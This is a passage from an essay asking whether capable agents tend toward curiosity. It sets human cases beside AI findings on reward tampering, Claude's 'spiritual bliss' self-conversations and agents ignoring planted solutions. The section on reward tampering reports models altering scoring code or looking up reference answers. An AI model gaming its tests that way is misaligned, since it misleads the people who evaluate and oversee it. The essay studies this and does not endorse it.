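An agent that tries to minimise surprise seems to have the opposite problem. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act in ways that keep their surprise low over the long run. Critics objected that such an animal should stay in a dark room forever, a problem that Van de Cruys and colleagues connect with autism.

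Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on what the animal expects. An animal that evolved to expect food, warmth and a varied world will find the dark room very surprising. They compare this to arriving at a football match and finding the ground empty. By the formula above, each dark moment carries about 6.6 bits of surprise for a creature that expects darkness 1% of the time, and about 0.01 bits for a cave animal that expects it 99% of the time.

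This explains why most animals leave the room, but it gives little support to the convergence claim. The animal leaves because of its expectations, which come from its evolutionary history, not its intelligence. An equally intelligent machine that had learned to expect darkness would stay, and if the room had a charger, it would not need to leave for energy either.

Csaky proposes a more general reason to leave. He suggests that if an agent has to keep interacting with the world, has imperfect senses, and finds that every action and change of plan takes effort, it will tend to get better at predicting its surroundings even if nobody rewards it for doing so. This is still a hypothesis, and Csaky says it would count against it if tighter limits made the agent's behaviour collapse instead. Even if he is right, such an agent would learn in order to save effort, so it might stop once it could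 predict its surroundings well enough, like a person who has found a comfortable routine.

### Raising the score without doing the task

Reward tampering is the closest artificial parallel to human self-stimulation with an electrode. An agent tampers when it interferes with the process that calculates its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A cleaning robot that scores points when its camera detects no dirt could cover the camera.

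Current systems do milder versions of this. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reported that some leading models had changed the scoring code or looked up the reference answers instead of solving the problem. The behaviour has not gone away. Cheating for reward was among the behaviours Anthropic investigated in its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 5*, a set of independent notes on the model's system card (a published report on testing).

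Unlike B-19 with his buttons, a model may never come to value its reward, which is a number that a program uses to adjust the model during training. Once people are using the model, it usually receives no reward, so it has nothing to stimulate. If it still tampers with a test, the most likely reason is that similar shortcuts were rewarded in training, which would make tampering more like a habit than a craving.

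Tampering would not necessarily end exploration either. A model has to examine its surroundings to find a weakness in the scoring code. A more powerful agent that cared about its reward counter might go on investigating anything that could threaten it, much as a person dependent on heroin has to keep finding ways to get more. It would be exploring without any wish to understand the world for its own sake. Pressman's estimate that AI successors will probably avoid wireheading is therefore weak evidence about whether they will be curious.

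### Two copies of Claude in conversation

One artificial case resembles contemplative cessation, at least on the surface. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on conversations between two copies of its model Claude Opus 4, which it had told little more than that they were free to do as they pleased. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved to effusive thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or messages that were blank or only described silence.

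In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this and called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to fall into from many starting points. The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

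This silence differs from a monk's. The model does the same calculation to produce a blank message as a sonnet, so a blank message isn't evidence that anything inside it has stopped. The set-up also required each copy to keep replying. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual language appeared. The silence may therefore be what two polite systems produce when they have nothing left to say but must still reply.

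In *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish, who both work at Anthropic, discuss possible causes. Bowman thinks fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's manner, taught Claude to take conversations in a warm, curious and open-hearted direction. When two copies talk, each responds to the other's warmth with a little more of its own, and after 50 rounds they have reached mantras and spirals. An interviewer objected that such a loop should become more and more manic, whereas these conversations calm down. Fish agreed that they go through distinct phases, and said he would not have guessed that they would arrive at this one theme so consistently.

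Training text may account for the calm ending. The interview also covers *The Void*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, which argues that developers never fully defined the character of an AI assistant, so the model fills it in with patterns from human writing. In much of that writing, people who discuss the oneness of all things then express gratitude and fall silent. A model that has learned those patterns might continue a conversation about oneness in the same way. Bowman noticed a resemblance to the Buddhist jhanas, in which joy gives way to calm, but he suspected it was a coincidence or a sign of something more general.

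If training text is the main cause, these conversations reflect the human contemplatives and provide almost no independent evidence that minds are drawn to stillness.

Models other than Claude also show this behaviour. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had six models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, and four reached the same state: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. The four come from different companies, but as Lopez-Sola and colleagues note, models share training data and methods, so they are not independent cases. Something similar may happen without a second copy. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that single models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families produced similar reports of inner experience when the prompt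 made them attend continuously to their own processing.

Later training seems to have weakened the tendency towards spiritual behaviour. *Section 5* lists a reduction in such behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview compared with the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview is also more capable than either, so the tendency has not grown steadily with ability.

### Whether language models explore

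Researchers have begun to give language models questionnaires similar to those that measure curiosity in people. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used a survey with a scale for whether respondents see the world as abundant and worth exploring or as dull. On average, the eight models scored below people, though they came closer to the human average on this scale than on the other three, which covered whether the world is good, safe and alive. But models learn from what people write, so their answers may reflect human opinion more than they predict what the models will do.

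Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, looked at behaviour instead. In three existing tests for AI agents, they planted the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. They then measured how often an agent saw the solution and how often it used it in any way, such as by opening the file.

| Test | Saw the solution | Used or opened it |
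|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in apps) | over 90% | under 7% |

In AppWorld, the instructions stated that one command "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in nearly 98% of the model gpt-oss-120b's attempts, and the model used the command in about 0.5%.

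Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate something relevant that they did not expect. Another possible explanation is that developers train models not to cheat, and opening a file called "solution" may look like cheating. Such caution probably does not explain everything, because gpt-oss-120b opened the files it had seen more often when it had more time to reason. On Terminal-Bench, the rate rose from 18% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest. None of the three models was among the most capable of 2026, so stronger ones may do better.

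The same model investigated more when it could think for longer, as the instrumental form of the convergence claim predicts. But a specialised editing tool made agents better at repairing software and less likely to investigate what they had found. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with the tool follow a learned routine instead of looking around first.

Narrow practice had a similar effect. A model trained only on AppWorld tasks solved 44% of them at the first attempt, while one trained on more varied tasks solved 35%. But with ten attempts, the narrowly trained model solved 66% and the other solved 69%. The narrowly trained model was also less likely to use the planted solution. Its training had made it better at one approach and less likely to try others. Riefer and colleagues' shoppers also narrowed their choices, though perhaps because their tastes had changed.

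Amayuelas and colleagues argue that researchers should not call current language-model agents curious at all. In their view, a curious agent must do four things:

1. Predict how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Improve those predictions from what it observes.
3. Choose actions partly because they will improve its predictions.
4. Keep the improvement after the original observations have dropped out of its working memory.

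They add a fifth requirement for open-ended curiosity, that the agent chooses what to investigate. For example, a curious agent studying a new material would work out which experiment best distinguished its hypotheses and do that one first, rather than test them in any order.

By this standard Voyager, the Minecraft-playing system that Pressman cites as an example of active learning, is not curious. It stores and reuses skills that worked, but it has no part that checks its predictions and looks for ways to improve them. Amayuelas and colleagues say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in systems whose workings are harder to inspect. They also name three systems, including WorldLLM, that choose actions by what they expect to learn, so engineers can build the behaviour on purpose. Meeting all five requirements would not show that a system values knowledge for its own sake, because its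 designers could simply have rewarded it for better predictions.

### Mechanisms without frequencies

The human cases are useful mainly as a source of mechanisms to look for in machines. Habits can crowd out exploration in a language model as well as in a shopper. A system can also be capable but lack initiative. Most chatbots answer well but do nothing until somebody sends them a message, a little like the professor who sat in silence until Habib asked him a question. However, the chatbot's passivity comes from its design, and a developer can end it by running the model in a loop with a goal.

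Other mechanisms probably won't carry over in the same form. Incentive sensitisation depends on how dopamine neurons respond to drugs. Older people's sense that time is short has no obvious counterpart in a program that its owners can copy and restart. Buddhists seek cessation because they find ordinary experience unsatisfactory, and nobody knows whether any AI finds anything unsatisfactory.

The human frequencies are even weaker evidence about machines. How many people become addicted depends on prices, laws and friends, and the correlation between intelligence and curiosity may depend on children enjoying their successes at school. Developers choose a model's training and can change it if customers dislike the result.

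Intelligent people with very little curiosity live among many others who are curious and can make up for it. But if a company trains one model and runs a million copies of it, all the copies will have much the same level of curiosity, whether high or low.
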